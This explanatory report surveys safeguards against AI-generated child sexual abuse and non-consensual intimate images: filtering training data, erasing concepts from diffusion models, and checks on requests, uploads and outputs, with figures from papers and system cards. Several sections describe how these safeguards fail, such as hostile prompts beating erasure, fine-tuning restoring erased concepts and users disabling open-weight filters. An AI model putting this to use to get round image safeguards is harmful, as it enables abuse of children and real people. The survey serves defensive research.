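With the filtered models, at most 12 requests raised this chance to 95 per cent, which implies that at least one request in five succeeded. The children looked six to eight years older than those from unfiltered models, but on average they were still recognisably under 18. The model trained on the larger collection, which was still smaller than commercial datasets, needed fewer requests. This was probably in part because the filter had left an estimated 519,000 children in that collection, against 9,800 in the smaller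 one.

The filter also affected harmless pictures. One filtered model was worse at drawing playgrounds, probably because removing images of children had also removed most photographs of playgrounds. Requests for a mother produced older women. A standard measure of average image quality mostly showed no significant change, so a developer who relied on it alone would have missed these effects.

Glasses are an imperfect substitute for sexual content, and the test provides little evidence about images that don't show a face. It does show that an automatic filter with high recall can leave enough examples in the training data for a model to learn the concept.

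### Filtering out unsafe content

In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) instead trained the same model on collections in which between 0 and 9.6 per cent of the images were unsafe. The unsafe images included nudity, sexual content, violence and weapons, but no CSAM. Each trained model then generated 10,000 images, 90 per cent of them from prompts written to elicit unsafe content.

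| Unsafe images in training data | Unsafe images produced |
|---|---|
| 0% | 16.6% |
| 1.2% (the original collection) | 20.6% |
| 5% | 25.5% |
| 9.6% | 26.4% |

Ordinary prompts produced about 1 per cent unsafe images at every level of filtering, so filtering helps only when someone tries to misuse the model. The share of unsafe images in the training data mattered more than their number. The same 96,000 unsafe images led to 20.6 per cent unsafe output in a collection of 8 million, but 26.2 per cent in a collection of 1 million. Filtering reduced nudity and sexual content the most, which is encouraging for preventing abuse images.

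Yet even the model trained on supposedly clean data often produced unsafe images. To rule out missed examples as the cause, Friedrich and colleagues removed every picture that any of four classifiers had flagged, but the rate of unsafe images fell only to 13.6 per cent. The most likely explanation is again that the model combined safe elements into unsafe pictures.

Friedrich and colleagues found that filtering did not measurably reduce average image quality. This is compatible with the problem with playgrounds, because they removed only 1.2 per cent of the images, whereas the filter for children removed more than a quarter. Their measures were also averages, which can hide damage to a single concept.

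### The pressure to restore what was removed

Stability AI filtered adult content out of the data for Stable Diffusion 2.0, released in November 2022. Some users complained that the model was no longer any good for nudity, celebrities or imitating artists, and some abandoned it. Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Video Deepfake Abuse*, later counted the adapted versions of each generation on a large model-sharing site:

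| Generation | Adapted models tagged as unsafe for work | Ratio to other adapted models |
|---|---|---|
| 1.x, little filtering | 37,075 | 0.49 |
| 2.x, adult content filtered | 186 | 0.20 |
| SDXL, filtering not disclosed | 19,015 | 0.69 |

The drop from 37,075 to 186 makes filtering look more effective than it was. Based on the ratios, the 2.x models also had only about 930 other adaptations, compared with about 76,000 for 1.x, so people adapted 2.x far less for other purposes too. The fall in the ratio, from 0.49 to 0.20, is a fairer measure, though changes in the models' design may also have contributed.

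Kamachee and colleagues infer from the later rise that Stability AI went back to training on sexual content with SDXL in 2023, though the company didn't disclose in its technical report whether it had. It was clearly under commercial pressure to do so, since users could stay with the older model. Outsiders often can't check what a developer filtered. Among ten popular open-weight video generators, Kamachee and colleagues found only one whose technical report mentioned removing sexual content from the training data, and that report covered it in a single sentence.

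### How long the benefit lasts

Developers usually train a finished model further to make its pictures more attractive, and this can unintentionally undo some of the filtering. Friedrich and colleagues fine-tuned all their models on a small set of pictures that four classifiers had rated entirely safe. Unsafe output from the cleanest model rose from 16.6 to 25.3 per cent, higher than the 20.6 per cent that the model trained on the original collection had produced before fine-tuning. The other models trained on about 8 million images also became less safe, but by smaller amounts. Filtering still helped, though the gap between the cleanest and the most contaminated model narrowed from 9.8 to 6.9 percentage points. Part of the increase may have occurred because the pictures became more realistic, which makes unsafe content easier for classifiers to detect.

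Deliberate fine-tuning is a greater problem. Creţu and colleagues found that it could restore a missing concept even after perfect filtering, and concluded that removing children from the data gives open-weight models no protection. Kamachee and colleagues are more optimistic because they consider how many people misuse a model, and having to fine-tune it first will deter some of them. Both can be right, since a step that deters a casual user will not stop a determined offender, who may also download an adapter that someone else has made. A hosted provider can prevent users from fine-tuning its model, but still needs to repeat its safety tests after each round of its own training.

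## Removing concepts from a trained model

Concept erasure changes a trained model so that it can no longer depict a chosen concept, such as nudity, a painter's style or a celebrity's face. A developer can use it to remove sexual content from a finished model without retraining from scratch on cleaner data. It targets the concept however the model learned it, so it may also stop images that the model would otherwise compose from harmless parts. Nudity is the natural target for preventing abuse, as it is when developers filter training data. Academic researchers generally cannot lawfully test whether a model produces CSAM, so they report how often it produces nudity of any kind.

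### The erasure target

Many later methods build on a technique from 2023 that turns ordinary text guidance around. Write e(x,c,t) for the network's estimate of the noise in a noisy picture x at step t when the request is c, and e(x,t) for its estimate without any text. In this notation, ordinary guidance with strength w is:

e(x,t) + w[e(x,c,t) − e(x,t)]

Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, wanted a model in which the name of a concept pushes the picture away from it. They started from the probability that the edited model produces a given picture:

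P_new(x) ∝ P(x) / P(c|x)^k

P(x) is the probability of picture x under the original model, P(c|x) is the chance that concept c describes the picture, and k is the strength of the erasure. If k is 1, and one picture has a 90 per cent chance of showing the concept while another has a 1 per cent chance, dividing by these chances multiplies the second picture's probability relative to the first by 90.

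Bayes' rule says that P(c|x) = P(x|c)P(c)/P(x). Substituting this and taking logarithms gives:

log P_new(x) = log P(x) − k[log P(x|c) − log P(x)] + constant

The constant contains P(c), which is the same for every picture. A diffusion model never calculates these probabilities, but its noise estimates reveal their slopes, meaning how each log probability changes as the picture changes. At a given noise level, the estimate equals the slope multiplied by a fixed negative number. That number is the same for every term, so noise estimates can take the place of the slopes:

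target for the edited model's e(x,c,t) = e(x,t) − k[e(x,c,t) − e(x,t)]

A real estimate contains thousands of numbers, but one is enough to show the effect. Suppose the original model estimates 0.20 without text and 0.50 with the word "nudity", a difference of 0.30.

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, guidance with w = 2 | 0.20 + 2 × 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Erasure target with k = 1 | 0.20 − 1 × 0.30 | −0.10 |
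| Erasure target with k = 3 | 0.20 − 3 × 0.30 | −0.70 |
| Edited model (k = 1), guidance with w = 2 | 0.20 + 2 × (−0.10 − 0.20) | −0.40 |

The word raised the guided estimate by 0.60 in the original model but lowers it by 0.60 in the edited model, so asking for nudity steers the picture away from it. This assumes that training reaches the target exactly and leaves the estimate without text unchanged, which is only roughly true in practice.

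### Fine-tuning the denoiser

To train a model towards this target, Gandikota and colleagues make two copies of it and freeze one. The other copy partly denoises a picture of the concept. The frozen copy then estimates the noise in that picture twice, once with the concept's name and once without, and the program combines the two estimates into the target. The program then adjusts the trainable copy so that its own estimate is closer to the target. A thousand updates are enough, and the developer supplies only the name of the concept. By comparison, training Stable Diffusion 2.0 on filtered data took 150,000 processor-hours.

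The effect of removing a concept depends on which weights the developer trains. Cross-attention layers connect the image to the words of the request, so changing them mostly affects requests that mention the concept. This works well for an artist's style. Nudity has to be removed even when the request doesn't mention it, so Gandikota and colleagues changed the other layers instead.

They tested the method on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with 4,703 prompts. A nudity classifier found exposed body parts in 796 images from the original model and 134 from the edited one. Stable Diffusion 2.0, with its filtered training data, produced 417. Stronger erasure removed more nudity but made the model worse at drawing ordinary objects, as judged by how often an image classifier recognised them:

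| Strength k | Nudity removed | Loss of accuracy on ordinary objects |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 7% |
| 3 | 88% | 14% |
| 10 | 92% | 34% |

Raising k from 1 to 10 removed nine more percentage points of nudity but caused almost five times as much damage. Erasing whole classes of objects had uneven results. Removing the French horn worked almost perfectly but distorted other objects, while a model with "church" erased often still drew churches, only without crosses.

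One cause of such damage may be that the target steers the model away from the concept without giving it anything suitable to draw instead. Kim, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency-Preserving Concept Erasure via Unsafe-Safe Pairing and Directional Fisher-Weighted Adaptation*, therefore replace the estimate without text with one for a safe counterpart s:

e(x,s,t) − k[e(x,c,t) − e(x,s,t)]

The PAIR method creates clothed counterparts by generating pictures of naked people and using an image editor to dress them, keeping the person and background the same. It trains a number of parameters equal to 0.05 per cent of the model's total, compared with about 95 per cent for an older method from 2023. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, PAIR left nudity in 2.7 per cent of test images, compared with 8 per cent for the older method.

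PAIR's advantage in preserving the rest of the scene is less clear. It scored 75.1 for structural similarity to the original picture, barely above the older method's 74.6, although people comparing four methods chose PAIR's picture 49 per cent of the time. PAIR also begins by generating the unwanted images, so a developer could not lawfully apply it directly to CSAM. They would have to erase adult nudity instead and rely on that to suppress CSAM as well.

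Fine-tuning adds no computation when the model later generates images. But a developer usually has to repeat the optimisation, or store extra weights, for each concept, as *Erasing Without Collateral Damage* (2026) points out.

### Solving for new attention weights

Closed-form methods skip the gradual training and calculate new cross-attention weights directly. In these layers, a weight matrix W turns each word's vector v into features that the denoiser uses. The developer picks a harmless anchor word with vector a, and a set of words with vectors p whose meaning should stay the same. The program then finds the new matrix W′ that minimises:

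Σ‖W′v − Wa‖² + Σ‖W′p − Wp‖²

The first sum makes the erased words produce the anchor's features, and the second protects the other words. Linear algebra gives the solution in one step, so these edits are much faster than fine-tuning and need no training images.

An example with single numbers shows why the edit can fall short. Let W = 1, v = 2, a = 1 and p = 1. Both words should now produce 1, but the expression is smallest when W′ = 0.6. The erased word then produces 1.2 and the protected word 0.6, so the erasure is incomplete and a harmless word has changed. Both goals are much easier to satisfy with the matrices in a real model, but *Zero-Residual Concept Erasure via Progressive Alignment in Text-to-Image Model* (2025) reports that nearly all existing closed-form methods still leave an error of this kind, and that complex prompts tend to amplify it.

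Tests of UCE, a widely used closed-form method, fit this explanation. *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Kil, Nam and colleagues, 2026) reports that UCE cut the share of fully explicit images from 33 to 16 per cent on one set of 142 prompts. On 1,000 prompts designed to defeat safeguards, the share was 64 per cent before the edit and 65 per cent after it.

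### Realigning the text encoder

A developer can also change the text encoder instead of the denoiser. In *TEA*, Farashah, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained an encoder to represent explicit requests as if they were harmless, using 250 pairs of prompts that described the same scene with and without nudity.

The method trains two networks against each other. A discriminator learns to classify whether a prompt was explicit from the encoder's output, and the encoder is trained to make this impossible. A second training objective keeps the representations of harmless prompts close to their original values, so that the encoder doesn't defeat the discriminator by giving all prompts similar representations.

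A mathematical bound motivates this approach. Let g be the largest gap that any classifier from a suitable family can achieve between the share of explicit prompts it flags and the share of harmless prompts it flags. Then:

risk on explicit prompts ≤ risk on harmless prompts + g

Risk here means the chance that the image shows the concept. If harmless prompts produce nudity 1 per cent of the time and g is 5 percentage points, explicit prompts can produce it at most 6 per cent of the time. The bound holds on average for the kinds of prompts it describes, not for every request somebody might invent. In practice, training made the two kinds of prompts harder to tell apart but didn't guarantee a particular value of g.

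TEA trains in about five seconds and adds no time to generation. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, a standard score for how well harmless images match their captions fell from 31.5 to 30.7 with TEA. Farashah and colleagues compared eleven methods on that model, and every one that disturbed general image quality less than TEA still let more than 30 per cent of hostile prompts produce nudity.

Researchers can also erase particular people from the encoder. When Farashah and colleagues erased ten celebrities at once, a face classifier recognised them in fewer than 1 per cent of images, while its accuracy on other celebrities fell from 90 to 83 per cent. This could help prevent non-consensual intimate images requested using a person's name, but it would not help someone whose likeness comes from an uploaded photograph.

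### Steering during generation

Some methods leave the weights unchanged and intervene while the model makes an image. The version Kil and colleagues published in November 2026 uses a small set of examples, grouped into narrower concepts such as "naked body", each with a safe alternative such as "clothed person".

At every step, the program compares the direction in which the user's request pulls the picture with the direction of the unwanted concept. If the two are similar enough, the program switches the safeguard on for the remaining steps. It then finds the regions of the picture that resemble one of the unwanted ideas, and assigns each location to the idea it resembles most. In each region, it changes the usual guided estimate to:

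guided estimate + s × mask × [e(x,safe,t) − e(x,harm,t)]

The mask is close to zero where the picture needs no correction, and s sets the strength. Older steering methods often push the whole picture away from one broad description, which can also change harmless parts.

The developer needs no training run and can add a concept by editing the examples, though choosing the examples and calibrating the thresholds takes some work. The extra noise estimates make each step slower, but Kil and colleagues compensated by using fewer steps. With 10 steps, their method matched or beat other steering methods that used 50, and it ran about three times faster. Such a safeguard suits a hosted service but gives little protection once users run the model themselves.

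### How researchers measure success

Most researchers test removal by running a fixed set of prompts and counting how often a classifier still detects nudity. The result depends heavily on the classifier. When Kim and colleagues applied two of them to images from the unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4, one detected nudity in 51 per cent and the other in 30 per cent. Definitions of nudity also vary. *Beyond Text Prompts* (2026) includes exposed feet, armpits and bellies, so an image of someone in sandals could count as a failure.

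A model can also pass a safety test by producing nonsense. Kil and colleagues showed that the usual yes-or-no classifiers often rate such images as safe. They instead used a vision-language model, which can interpret pictures and text, to sort images into safe, partly explicit, fully explicit and irrelevant. Its labels matched those of human judges on 93 per cent of the sexual images they checked. On one set of hostile prompts, a model edited with RECE, a closed-form method, produced no fully explicit images, but 46 per cent of its images no longer showed what the prompt described.

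Their main safety score counts partly explicit images as successes. That may be reasonable for a general content policy, but it is too lenient for pictures of a real person, because an image showing them partly undressed may also harm them.

Researchers usually measure general image quality with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated images with those of a reference collection. Lower scores are better, but scores from different papers are often not comparable. Kim and colleagues report 16.9 for PAIR and 17.6 for the original model, whereas Kil and colleagues report 6.3 for their method because they use the original model's images as the reference. FID also provides little information about individual concepts, so researchers separately test whether the model can still draw related objects, styles or people.

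Even a careful comparison may partly reflect how well each method was tuned. *Empty SPACE* (2026) reports that the best wording for erasing nudity varies with the model and the method.

### Results on old and new models

Many papers still use Stable Diffusion 1.4, which dates from 2022. That makes it easy to compare methods, but developers learn less about the models people use now. The following results from 2026 include newer models and a different type of generator. Each row has its own prompts and classifier, so only the change from "before" to "after" is meaningful.

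| Source | Model | Prompts | Explicit images before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | From real users | 51.0% | 2.7% |
| Kil and colleagues | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 1,000 hostile prompts | 63.8% | 15.4% |
| Farashah and colleagues | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Three hostile sets | 92.6% | 1.1% |
| Farashah and colleagues | Stable Diffusion 3.5 | Three hostile sets | 42.8% | 7.5% |

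TEA removed 99 per cent of the explicit images on the old model but 82 per cent on the newer one. The steering method was also less effective on a newer model. Across seven kinds of harmful content, it raised the share of acceptable images from 35 to 74 per cent on Stable Diffusion 1.4, but only from 41 to 65 per cent on Stable Diffusion 3. Each method still beat the alternatives in the same test, so tests on old models seem to be a better guide to which methods work than to how well they work.

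The choice between fine-tuning and steering also matters on newer models. *Uni-AdaVD* (2026) reports that its steering method produced fewer nudity detections than other steering methods on Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX, a more recent family of open-weight models. A fine-tuning method removed more nudity than Uni-AdaVD on both.

Erasure also works on generators that are not diffusion models. An autoregressive generator builds an image from a sequence of small units called tokens, much as a language model builds a sentence from words. *Obliviate* (Shakibania, Grebe and colleagues, 2026) applies the 2023 formula to the model's scores for the next token instead of its noise estimates. On one set of prompts, this reduced the share of images with nudity from 46 to 4 per cent on the Liquid model, from 46 to 5 per cent on Emu3-Gen, and from 62 to 18 per cent on Janus-Pro.

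Doubling the erasure strength on Emu3-Gen roughly halved the remaining nudity but again reduced image quality, worsening FID from 15 to 26. Erasing several concepts together was harder. When Shakibania and colleagues erased one or two objects from Janus-Pro, the model stopped drawing them completely, but when they erased five, the objects still appeared in 48 per cent of test images.

Black Forest Labs' *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026) reports tests of FLUX.2, a family of models the company has released. The company filtered the training data and then fine-tuned the models to suppress certain concepts. It hired an outside firm, Cinder, to test them with almost 4,000 prompts, including requests to edit uploaded photographs, and human reviewers checked the results for potential CSAM and non-consensual intimate images. Suppression reduced the number of "vulnerabilities" by 77 to 98 per cent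 compared with earlier versions of the same models.

These tests are closer to real abuse than counts of nudity, and comparing versions of the same model separates the effect of later training from the effect of filtering the data. But Black Forest Labs commissioned and published the evaluation. The company gave violation rates only relative to the worst model tested, so a 98 per cent reduction could still leave many successful requests if the starting rate was high.

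### Deleted or merely disconnected

All these measurements concern what a model produces when someone asks for the concept. An edited model might have lost the ability to depict the concept, or only the connection between it and the words that normally prompt it. Gandikota and colleagues originally believed that users could not get around their erasure even with access to the weights. Since then, researchers have often recovered erased concepts from models that had stopped producing them on request.

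TEA disconnects the concept by design. It changes how the encoder represents explicit requests but leaves the denoiser's weights unchanged. Steering methods leave the whole model intact. Fine-tuning the denoiser could in principle remove the ability to generate explicit images, but the fall in nudity detections doesn't show whether it has.

*When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways erasure might work. In "guidance-based avoidance", the model avoids the concept but could still depict it. In "destruction-based removal", the model becomes unlikely to depict the concept at all, so it tends to produce something similar instead. The study compared seven methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4, using objects and art styles but not nudity. Methods that seemed to remove a concept more thoroughly also did more harm to unrelated concepts. After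 a UCE edit, a classifier still recognised unrelated concepts in 75 per cent of images, compared with 52 per cent after a method that directly trained the model to make the erased concept less likely.

The distinction is useful, but it doesn't divide methods cleanly. In some of the edited models in the study, the concept appeared thoroughly erased in one test but not in another. Lu and colleagues recommend several independent tests, because passing one is poor evidence that the concept is gone.

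Looking inside the model can help assess erasure. In *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026) compared internal activity before and after erasure and tested whether the edited models still responded to the concept. The results differed widely between concepts and methods. Because the audit uses information from the original model, a response does not prove that the edited model had retained the whole concept on its own. If there is no response, the concept may still be present, because the result applies only to that particular test.

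Some researchers try to make the erasure harder to bypass, for example by training the model against prompts optimised to defeat it. In Farashah and colleagues' comparison, a method of this type reduced the success rate of hostile prompts on Stable Diffusion 1.4 to 1.4 per cent, close to TEA's 1.1 per cent, but it needed much more computation and its images matched harmless captions less well.

A concept that stays suppressed under hostile prompts may still return when somebody trains the model further. *Erased but Recoverable* (2026) argues that researchers have paid too little attention to this and proposes an additional criterion, "erasure persistence", which requires a concept to stay suppressed after later fine-tuning. Farashah and colleagues acknowledge that this remains an open problem for TEA. Black Forest Labs expects its safeguards to increase the expertise, data and computing power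 that an abuser needs. This is plausible, but the company's evaluation did not measure resistance to fine-tuning or LoRA adapters.

On a hosted service, where the provider controls the model, blocking users from reaching a concept is almost as good as deleting it, provided the safeguard also covers uploaded photographs and the provider checks it again after every update. Developers of open-weight models have more reason to want true deletion. But even an erasure that retraining can undo may have legal value for them, because the EU's new bans require safeguards to withstand foreseeable circumvention only where the circumvention needs no significant technical modification.

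## Refusing requests and filtering outputs

A provider that runs its own image generator can refuse an abusive request before making any image, or use an output filter to block the finished image before the user sees it. Large providers combine the two with checks on accounts and uploaded photographs, because each check uses information that the others don't.

### One request, step by step

Suppose a man uploads a photograph of a colleague to a chatbot and asks for a version in which she is naked.

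The provider can first check the user's account for information that the new request doesn't contain. It may find that the service refused four similar requests from him that morning, or that it banned him last year under another name. But a new account has no history, and if he is using another company's app, the provider may know only which company passed the request on. In its *CSAM guidance*, OpenAI therefore asks developers who build on its models to send a stable identifier for each user, so that it can trace abuse to one person with less risk of disrupting access for the app's other users.

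Next, a prompt classifier checks the text. This takes much less computation than generating an image, and the text may contain facts that the image would not show. A user may write that the person is 15, or that she must never find out. However, the classifier doesn't process any photograph the user uploads, and a request with an abusive purpose may be worded harmlessly.

In a chatbot, a language model usually reads the conversation and passes instructions to the image generator. It can refuse a request, and because it also reads the earlier messages, it may detect a purpose that isn't apparent from the latest one. OpenAI trains some of its models to turn a harmful request into a safe picture, so someone who asks to have a colleague undressed in a photo might get a picture of the colleague fully dressed. A language model's decisions can vary with the wording of a request, so providers don't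 rely on them alone.

The uploaded photograph needs its own checks. OpenAI uses hash matching to find known abuse images and a Thorn classifier to look for new ones. If the upload is itself CSAM, a US provider has to report it, whatever the user wanted done with it. The colleague's photograph is an ordinary portrait and passes both checks. The system has to check the photograph and the instruction together to recognise the abuse. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) describes a combined check of this kind among the safeguards on the company's image generator. No check can establish whether the woman consented, so the provider needs a general rule, such as never sexualising a photograph of a real person.

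If the request passes the earlier checks, the generator makes an image and the output filter inspects it. This filter is the only check that examines the image itself, so only it can catch a sexual image produced by accident from a harmless request. But the image alone doesn't show whether the woman in it is a real person. The filter can assess that better if it also receives the request and the upload.

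After blocking a request or an image, the provider must decide how to respond to the user. In November 2026 OpenAI added warnings to ChatGPT for people who try to find abuse material, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026). The warnings cover the consequences and where to get help. OpenAI also removes the conversation and suspends access for 24 hours. After repeated violations, it can impose longer suspensions and may eventually close the account or report the user to the authorities. OpenAI has also joined Lantern, a programme through which companies share signals about child sexual exploitation, which may help one company recognise an offender whom another has banned.

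### How an output filter decides

The first public release of Stable Diffusion, in August 2022, came with an output filter that was simple enough to explain in full. It used CLIP, a neural network that turns pictures and captions into lists of numbers, called embeddings, so that a picture and a fitting caption get similar lists. The filter calculated the embedding of each finished image and compared it with 17 fixed embeddings that stood for sexual concepts. Its measure of closeness was cosine similarity:

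cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ × ‖v‖)

To calculate u · v, the program multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results. It then divides by the lengths of both vectors, so that only their directions count. For example, if a concept has the embedding (4, 3), an image with the embedding (3, 4) has a similarity of 24 / 25 = 0.96, while one with the embedding (4, −3) has a similarity of 7 / 25 = 0.28. If the threshold is 0.9, the filter blocks the first image and allows the second.

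The real embeddings had 768 numbers, and each concept had its own, much lower threshold. If an image exceeded any threshold, the user got a black square. The filter became stricter if an image matched any of three further concepts, which apparently related to young children.

The filter's list covered only sexual content, so violent pictures got through. Measuring an image's similarity to a fixed concept is also a crude way to tell pornography from a picture of a life-drawing class, and the filter did not check the request or any uploaded photograph. Because Stable Diffusion was an open-weight model, users could switch the filter off.

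A trained classifier learns the boundary from examples instead. People label many images, and a training program adjusts the classifier until its scores match the labels as closely as possible. The moderation company Hive offers one such product with Thorn. According to Hive's *CSAM Detection*, it first turns an image into an embedding and permanently deletes the original. It then divides a total score of 1 among three classes. In Hive's sample result for an abuse image, "csam" gets 0.98, and "pornography" and "other" get 0.01 each. A separate class for adult pornography is useful because a filter that measured only sexual content could not distinguish illegal abuse images from lawful pornography.

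The customer still has to choose a threshold. A service might block every image that scores above 0.5 but send only those above 0.9 to a reviewer.

The newest kind of filter is a multimodal judge, a vision-language model that applies a written policy to each picture. OpenAI filters outputs with what it calls a safety reasoning model, which it trained to reason about the intent of the request as well as the content policy. Such a judge can accept a picture of a woman in a swimsuit in an advertisement but treat the same picture as abusive when the user has asked to undress a colleague. The provider can also change the policy without collecting thousands of new examples. However, a large model takes more time and computing power than a small classifier, and its verdicts can vary. The *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) reports that when OpenAI tested an earlier version, it graded each image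 by the consensus of ten judgements, which would take a lot of computing power if done for every picture that users request.

### Measuring a filter

A filter can miss an abusive image or flag a harmless one. Recall is the share of abusive images that the filter catches. The false positive rate is the share of harmless images that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged images that are abusive.

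Suppose a service checks 10 million images, of which 100 are abusive. Its filter has a recall of 90 per cent and a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abusive images | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless images | about 10,000 | about 9,989,900 | 9,999,900 |

The filter catches 90 of the 100 abusive images and is right about 999 harmless images in every 1,000. Yet it produces about 10,090 flags, so its precision is:

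90 / 10,090 ≈ 0.9 per cent

More than 99 per cent of the flags are wrong because harmless images outnumber abusive ones by almost 100,000 to one. Perfect recall would add only ten correct flags, but cutting the false positive rate to 0.01 per cent would raise precision to about 8 per cent.

Precision also depends on where the provider uses the filter. If the provider runs the same filter on 10 million images from a more suspicious source, of which 10,000 are abusive, it will flag about 19,000 images, and 9,000 of those flags, or 47 per cent, will be correct. A filter that is precise in a test with many abuse images may therefore be much less precise on ordinary traffic.

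The fourth common measure, AUROC, doesn't depend on a threshold. For a content classifier, it is the chance that a randomly chosen abusive image gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. If two abusive images score 0.9 and 0.6, and two harmless ones score 0.7 and 0.2, the abusive image has the higher score in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect classifier would get 1.

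AUROC is useful for comparing classifiers, but it doesn't reflect how rare abuse is. The filter in the example could have an AUROC above 0.99 and still send reviewers 111 harmless images for each abusive one. A provider estimating how many images it will block, or how many reviewers it will need, has to look at recall and the false positive rate at the threshold it will use.

### When two checks are better than one

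If two checks each miss 10 per cent of abusive images, together they might miss only 1 per cent. But this is true only if their errors are independent, meaning that an image which gets past the first check is no more likely than any other to get past the second. The general rule is:

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed)

If two checks each miss 10 per cent of what they should block and their errors are independent, together they miss 1 per cent (0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01). If the second check misses half of what the first one missed, together they miss 5 per cent (0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05). If both make exactly the same mistakes, the second check adds nothing and they still miss 10 per cent.

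OpenAI's test of ChatGPT Images 2.0, published in April 2026, shows how independent two real checks were. The company wrote prompts to elicit images that would break its rules on sexual content, violence and other subjects, and used a grading model to identify the images that did. It then measured how many of those images its prompt check and its image check would each have caught. It tested the ordinary "instant" mode and a "thinking" mode, in which the model reasons before it draws. The last row shows the result expected if the two checks were independent.

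| | Instant | Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Images that broke the rules | 685 of 3,112 | 464 of 6,944 |
| Caught by the image check | 87.3% | 76.9% |
| Caught by the prompt check | 77.2% | 47.8% |
| Caught by at least one | 96.1% | 87.5% |
| Missed by both | 3.9% | 12.5% |
| Missed by both, if errors were independent | 2.9% | 12.0% |

In instant mode, both checks missed the same 27 images, when about 20 would be expected if their errors were independent. In thinking mode, both missed the same 58, against an expected 56. The errors overlapped somewhat, but the prompt check still caught 60 of the 87 images that the image check had missed in instant mode, probably because one check examines the prompt and the other examines the image. Two image classifiers trained on the same pictures might miss more of the same images.

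The overlap may be larger than these figures. The grader was also a model, and if it missed some of the same images as the image check, those images aren't counted in either the 685 or the 464.

Recall alone is also misleading for thinking mode. The checks caught a smaller share of its unsafe images, perhaps because the obvious ones were already gone. OpenAI had trained this mode to turn harmful requests into safe pictures, and only 6.7 per cent of the images it generated broke the rules, compared with 22 per cent in instant mode. Both modes let through unsafe images at almost the same rate, about 0.8 and 0.9 per cent of everything they generated.

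False positives also add up across checks, so each check a provider adds can lead it to refuse more harmless requests. If either of two checks can block a request, and each wrongly flags a different 0.1 per cent of harmless requests, the service will refuse 0.2 per cent of them.

### What the system cards report

OpenAI released ChatGPT Images 2.5, which has two models, Sunburst and Flare, in September 2026. The company tested the whole system instead of its separate checks, again using prompts written to produce forbidden images.

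| Prompts | Model | Safe image | Blocked | Unsafe image shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All categories | Images 2.0 | 75.2% | 23.1% | 1.64% |
| All categories | 2.5 Sunburst | 77.0% | 21.9% | 1.09% |
| All categories | 2.5 Flare | 79.4% | 19.2% | 1.41% |
| Sexual content | Images 2.0 | 10.4% | 87.6% | 2.07% |
| Sexual content | 2.5 Sunburst | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% |
| Sexual content | 2.5 Flare | 14.5% | 84.5% | 1.04% |

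The fall from 2.07 to 0.52 per cent isn't statistically significant, so it doesn't establish that Sunburst blocks sexual images better than its predecessor. The percentages fit a set of 193 prompts, which would mean Sunburst showed one unsafe image and its predecessor four. With counts this small, Sunburst's true rate could easily be 2 per cent.

The result also depends on the test. Images 2.0 let through 0.9 per cent in OpenAI's April evaluation and 1.64 per cent in September, when it was the baseline for the newer models. Neither figure measures the rate in ordinary use, since hardly any users write prompts like these.

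Even a success rate of half a per cent gives a persistent offender a substantial chance of getting through. If each attempt independently had a 0.52 per cent chance of success, somebody who made 100 attempts would have a 41 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. After five attempts, the chance would be less than 3 per cent. Suspending an account after a few blocked requests can therefore prevent more abuse than a small improvement in the filter would, provided the offender can't easily open another account.

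OpenAI's categories are too broad to show how well the system prevents synthetic abuse images. "Sexual content" includes material that would be lawful elsewhere, and compromising pictures of real people share a category with religious satire. The company says it runs additional evaluations concerning minors, but it published no results in either system card.

Google publishes less about the safety of its image generators. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Image Model Card* (2025), *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* (2026) and *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Image* (2026) all list policies against CSAM and sexually explicit content. They also list safeguards, including filtered training data, further training of the model and safety filters in the product, and describe tests in which specialist teams tried to make the models break the rules. None of the three gives a rate of unsafe images, though the card from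 June 2026 compares nine image models on 13 measures of quality. Google's filters may be as good as OpenAI's or better, but outsiders can't tell from these documents.

### OpenAI's classifier for abuse images

On 16 November 2026 OpenAI released a classifier that estimates whether an image is CSAM and separately signals whether such material may be AI-generated. OpenAI trained and evaluated it with help from NCMEC, which gave the company controlled access to data from past cases. Few developers could lawfully train such a model on their own.

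In a test on images that users had uploaded, OpenAI estimated that the new classifier would flag 48 per cent fewer images than its existing tool and find about the same number of abusive ones. Fewer flags for the same finds mean higher precision:

1 / (1 − 0.48) ≈ 1.9

This agrees with OpenAI's statement that a flagged image was about twice as likely to show abuse. Reviewers' work would therefore fall by almost half, with recall no lower than the old tool's. The ratio alone doesn't give the precision, which might have risen from 5 to 10 per cent or from 40 to 77.

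Three companies that tested the classifier early also reported results, as Newsroom America relates:

- At fal, which hosts image and video models, reviewers confirmed 72 per cent of the high-confidence flags as new CSAM. This is precision at a strict threshold, so it doesn't show how much abuse scored below the threshold.
- At invideo AI, a video-generation service, one in four flagged cases led to a ban. The other cases were not necessarily false alarms, because a company may decide on a warning or lack enough evidence for a ban.
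- SafetyKit, which sells moderation software, found that the classifier detected 90 per cent of drawings and animations that sexualised children. This is recall, but only for one kind of material.

These results are encouraging because they come from different services. But all three companies were OpenAI's partners, and their figures can't be combined into one measure of accuracy.

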